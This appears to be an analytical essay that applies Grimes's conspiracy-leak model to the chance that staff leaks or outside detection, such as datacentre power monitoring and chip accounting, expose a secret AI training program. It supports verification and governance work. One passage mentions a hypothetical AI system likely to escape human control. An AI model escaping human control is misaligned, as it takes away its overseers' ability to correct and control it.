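The formula assumes that everyone has the same leak rate, that any leak exposes the secret, and that outsiders don't discover it on their own. The rate covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate whistleblowing.

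The 2016 paper also tried to let N shrink as conspirators died, and got this wrong. Its curve for 5,000 people rose to a 38% chance of exposure after 29 years and then fell, as if a secret could become unexposed. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out the mistake in the journal's comments, in a post by nmrqip (2016), *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, comparing it to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life". Grimes had put the current number of conspirators into a formula that assumes the number never changed. The fix, published that March by Grimes (2016) in *Correction*, adds up the risk over time instead:

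L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people who know at time s. If that number is constant, the result is the same as before, so the paper's main conclusions didn't change. An analysis of a secret AI program would need the corrected version because staff turnover increases the number of people who know. At a leak rate of 0.000245, if turnover raises that number from 160 to 220 over two years, the risk of a leak in that period is about 9%, compared with 7.4% if it stays at 160.

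### Three scandals and a leak rate

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after doctors knew that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. In the third scandal, Frederic Whitehurst revealed that examiners at the FBI laboratory were using unscientific tests.

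For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Case | N | What N counts | Years | p | Equivalent to one exposure per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | all NSA staff | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 244,000 person-years |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | recent officer numbers for the whole Public Health Service | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 238,000 person-years |
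| FBI laboratory | 500 | modern forensic staff | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 person-years |

Grimes deliberately chose large values of N. More people keeping a secret for the same time implies a lower leak rate, and Grimes wanted the estimates to favor the conspirators. For the same reason, the paper tests the hoaxes with the lowest of the three rates.

The assumption of one half adds more uncertainty than it seems to, because a secret can come out unusually early or late by chance. Even if Grimes had known N and t exactly, a single case would determine the yearly rate of exposure only to within a factor of about 60 with 90% confidence, which is as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the table.

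### The leak rate matters as much as the headcount

The next table gives the chance of exposure over five years.

| People who know | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 287, as on GPT-4's contributor list | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,254, as on Gemini's | 2.5% | 73% |

At the lowest rate, going from GPT-4's list to Gemini's multiplies the risk by about four. Keeping GPT-4's list and switching to the highest rate multiplies it by almost 50. Ten people at the highest rate are more likely to be exposed than 287 at the lowest, and 287 at the highest rate carry the same risk as about 17,200 at the lowest. An inspector with an exact count of a program's staff would know little about how likely it was to leak, because the risk depends so heavily on the rate.

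For a hidden program, the headcount that matters is the number of knowing participants. The middle estimates give these results:

| Program | Knowing participants | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known model | 50 | 0.02–1.2% | 0.04–2.4% | 0.1–5.9% |
| Advancing the frontier with heavy use of AI | 75 | 0.03–1.8% | 0.06–3.6% | 0.15–8.7% |
| Advancing the frontier with human researchers | 160 | 0.07–3.8% | 0.13–7.4% | 0.33–17% |

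Even a program of 560 people, the high estimate, would have only a 47% chance of being exposed within five years at the highest leak rate. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the staff of a hidden program pose little risk of exposing it.

These figures are probably too low. Grimes calculated the lowest rate as if everyone at the NSA knew about PRISM, including people who had never heard of it, but the table applies that rate only to people who do know. One consistent approach is to count everyone in both places. Including as many as 2,800 partly informed staff would bring the 160-person program to about 3,000 people and raise its two-year risk at the lowest rate from 0.13% to 2.4%.

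The other option is to count only knowing participants in both places, but nobody knows how many there were in the three scandals. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks PRISM could have involved hundreds of people or even tens. If 300 people were involved, the leak rate is 0.0004, a hundred times Grimes's estimate. At the FBI, 28 agents did the microscopic hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. If they were the only ones who knew, the rate is 0.0044, and the 160-person program has about a 40% chance of exposure in one year.

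That last figure is an extreme case, since Whitehurst's complaints covered much more than hair. But a rate well above Grimes's highest is plausible. Google's Dragonfly project, which about 300 people kept secret for 18 months, gives a rate of 0.002 by the same method. South Africa's nuclear weapons program, with about 3,000 person-years of work and no known leak to the public, suggests a lower rate, though it is compatible with the FBI figure, which would predict only 0.7 leaks.

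### Errors that lower the rate and errors that raise it

Overstating N lowers the estimate of p, but using only exposed secrets raises it, because the sample leaves out the secrets that lasted. This is one of Hagen's main objections to Grimes's model in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). As an illustration, if for every exposed program nine similar ones stayed hidden for just as long, the true rate would be about a tenth of the rate estimated from the exposed program alone.

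Grimes had acknowledged in the original paper that relying on exposed cases might make p too high. He argued that his other choices were so generous to conspirators that most real rates are probably higher than his estimate, and that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. The first argument is reasonable for PRISM, where N could easily be a hundred times too large. But Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't show how often small conspiracies stay hidden.

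The start dates also affect the rates, though less than the headcounts do. Grimes counted Tuskegee from 1947, when penicillin made it indefensible to leave the men untreated. Hagen objects that the study was unethical from its beginning in 1932, because the doctors were already deceiving the men about their disease. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate by 38%, to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which would make it the lowest of the three. For the FBI, Grimes counted from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would cut the rate to less than a tenth of Grimes's figure, but Grimes reasonably doubts that anyone knew about the problems that early.

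Hagen also uses Tuskegee as a counterexample. If 6,700 people could have exposed the study, as Grimes assumes, and it still lasted 40 years, then another secret of that size might last as long. This is a good reply to the claim that large secrets can't last, but a weaker one to claims about how often they do, since one case can be an exception. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the doctors hid the study from the patients but published their results in medical journals.

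The people who exposed the three scandals don't fit the model very well either. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all discovered wrongdoing by others and had never conspired to keep it secret. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, since all three worked inside or for the institutions they exposed and were much better placed than the public to find out. The organizers of a hidden AI program would therefore have reason to worry about partly informed staff as well as the people they trust. A technician or a researcher on a neighbouring project could expose the program without ever having agreed to keep it secret.

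In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross questions a more basic assumption, that the PRISM rate is a minimum for every other secret. This would be true only if no large organization had ever kept a secret better than the NSA kept PRISM. Others might threaten harsher punishments or choose more carefully whom to tell. Ross also doubts that a larger sample of exposed cases would help, because it would still leave out the organizations that were best at keeping secrets. An experiment would need volunteers who resembled professional secret-keepers and faced ruin if they talked, and no ethics board would approve that.

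Ross's paper mainly addresses what philosophers call the argument from loose lips, that a conspiracy theory must be false because somebody would have talked. With Grimes's own numbers, the argument fails for small groups. A conspiracy of 100 people, about the size a secret AI program would be, has only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century, and it would take roughly 7,300 years for the chance to reach 95%. It isn't plausible that 100 people could keep a secret that long, but the example shows that the risk of leaks hardly constrains a small program at the lowest rate.

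### Grimes's later version

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the corrected model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax. It keeps essentially the same lowest leak rate but converts it to a weekly rate, because the pandemic was recent.

That change has a large effect. In the 2016 calculation, a plot by 714,000 drug-company employees to hide a cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In the 2021 calculation, a plot by 886,640 would take 45 weeks. Very little of the difference is due to the extra people, since the yearly formula would still give the larger group about three years. The formula uses φ, a probability, as the average number of exposures per unit of time. Because a probability can't be more than one, the yearly version allows at most one exposure a year on average, even with a million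 conspirators, while the weekly version allows up to 52. This makes the results for very large conspiracies unreliable but barely affects small ones. For a program with 160 people over two years, the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points. With the weekly formula, Gemini's five-year figure would rise from 73% to 78%.

Grimes also responds to the objection that only a few people in each organization would need to know. He argues that limiting knowledge this way wouldn't protect a medical hoax, because scientists elsewhere check one another's results and would discover the fraud. This argument is fairly persuasive for false claims about a virus, but it doesn't apply to a hidden training run, which publishes no results for outsiders to check. The later paper tests how sensitive its conclusions are to p and N, but the smallest group tested has 25,000 people, far more than would know about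 any of the AI programs considered here.

### People who influence one another

Ross gives two reasons why leaks aren't independent. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years is probably more likely than a new recruit to keep it for the next year. People near the top can also threaten the people below them, so when the leaders stay silent, others are more likely to stay silent too.

If a secret is most likely to leak in its early years, an average over Tuskegee's 25 years understates the risk for an AI program that lasts only a year or two.

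Colleagues also share an employer, pay and grievances, so their leak rates tend to be high or low together. Leaks therefore cluster in some programs, while others have none. Suppose that half of all programs have Grimes's lowest leak rate and half have the highest. A program of 1,254 people then has, on average, a 38% chance of exposure in five years. If everyone instead had the average of the two rates, the chance would be 51%. The expected number of leaks is nearly the same, but when rates differ between programs, more of the leaks come from programs that an earlier leak has already exposed.

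One leak can also set off others. *Heavy context dependence* (2015) simulates an underground army whose members disclose themselves to communist officials. It connects 1,000 soldiers at random, with an average of five ties each. Three of them disclose spontaneously. If enough of the others are inclined to follow when disclosures reach them, nearly the whole network discloses.

A cascade of this kind affects what happens after the first successful leak, so it doesn't change Grimes's L, which counts only that leak. An organization might survive one person's story by denying it, but denial becomes much harder when ten colleagues confirm the details. The simulation's soldiers were revealing their own identities, not a shared project, so the size of the cascade is a poor guide to what engineers would do.

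### Leaks that nobody believes

Grimes assumes that any leak ends the secret. Hagen shows that this was false even for the cases Grimes used to estimate the leak rate. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also revealed relevant information. Newspapers and Congress paid some attention, but the program continued. Snowden succeeded where these earlier leakers had not because he brought documents.

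Leaks also failed in the other two scandals. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A group that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, then went to the Department of Justice and lost his job.

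Grimes's p is therefore closer to the rate of successful exposures than to the rate at which people talk. The gap between the two depends on who hears the leak. A newspaper needs proof before it can accuse a government of secretly training a frontier model. An inspector with the right to visit a site could check a vague tip within days, and an intelligence service could act on it without persuading the public. So the same 160 people might have a low rate of leaks to the public but a much higher rate to a rival government.

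The program's organization matters for similar reasons. A single employer can watch its staff, punish them and discredit anyone who talks. That is harder when one company owns the cluster, another prepares the data and a ministry pays the bills, because no single manager controls everyone who knows. So two programs, each with 75 participants who know the secret, could have quite different leak rates.

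### Rewards, vetting and detection from outside

Governments can try to raise p. Besides rewards and asylum, Scher suggests anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, lie detectors in interviews with high-risk researchers and officials, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. If such measures doubled the highest leak rate, the two-year risk for 160 people would rise from 7.4% to 14%, but nobody has measured how much they would raise it. Stings might work mainly by reducing N, because researchers recruited for a real covert project would have to wonder whether the offer was a trap.

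Organizers can lower the rate by choosing staff carefully. AI Frontiers calls people the leakiest part of any security project and says the FBI checked every Manhattan Project employee for a criminal history. But a clean record doesn't show whether someone sympathizes with a rival government, and the project still employed spies.

Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders in both papers. Adding it is simple. If q is the yearly rate at which outsiders discover the program, the formula becomes

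L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N + q])

Suppose q is 0.1, an invented figure equivalent to about a 10% chance of discovery each year. The 160-person program's two-year risk of exposure is then 18% at the lowest leak rate and 24% at the highest. Most of that risk now comes from outside the program, so the 60-fold uncertainty about p has little effect on the total.

The size of q depends on what outsiders can measure. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a verifier can recognize training from a site's electricity use, even when the operator tries to disguise it. The test examines five minutes at a time and wrongly flags 1% of periods at a site that isn't training anything. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence, but even the best-disguised runs set off several times as many alarms as a site that isn't training, so the verifier can become confident as alarms accumulate.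 Most disguises fail, and those that work slow the computation or make the model learn less efficiently.

This helps only if the verifier has power measurements for the site, which an undeclared data centre wouldn't supply willingly. Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate how large an undeclared cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, since it would allow a hidden cluster as large as the whole Abilene site. They judge that a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult but not impossible to conceal, and see whistleblower programs as a way to find what the other methods miss.

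### Secrets that need to last only a year or two

Grimes studied hoaxes that would have had to last for decades, but a secret AI program may not need to stay hidden nearly that long. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that a conspiracy succeeds if it stays secret until it has achieved its purpose, even if it is exposed afterwards. A government that discovers a rival's program only after the rival has trained and copied the model may be too late to stop it.

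The next table gives the largest number of people who can know the secret while the risk of a leak stays below 5%. The last column uses the rate from Dragonfly.

| Years of secrecy | Lowest p | Highest p | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,900 | 215 | 25 |
| 2 | 6,350 | 106 | 13 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 42 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 21 | 2 |

At the FBI laboratory's rate, a program with 160 knowing participants would keep its chance of exposure below 5% for one year but not for two. One with 75 would stay below 5% for two years but not for five. If the staff were as likely to leak as Dragonfly's were, no program the size of the middle estimates would stay below 5% for even a year, and the one with 160 people would have about a 25% chance of exposure in that time. The 5% limit is only an example, and a government that badly wanted the model might accept the higher risk.

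The time could be shorter still if AI does much of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company whose AI systems automate AI research and produce extremely powerful successors within a few months. A secret kept by 75 people would have a 0.9% chance of exposure in six months at the FBI rate and about a 7% chance at Dragonfly's. But according to the essay, the risk of leaks would grow with the importance of what the company is hiding. An engineer who wouldn't risk prison to reveal a somewhat better chatbot might do so to reveal a system that seemed likely to escape human control.

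Even a short training run may require keeping a secret for a long time. The organizers must recruit people and obtain chips before training starts, and everyone they approach learns something, including those who refuse. After training, a government that wants to use the model without admitting it exists has to keep the secret for as long as it uses the model.
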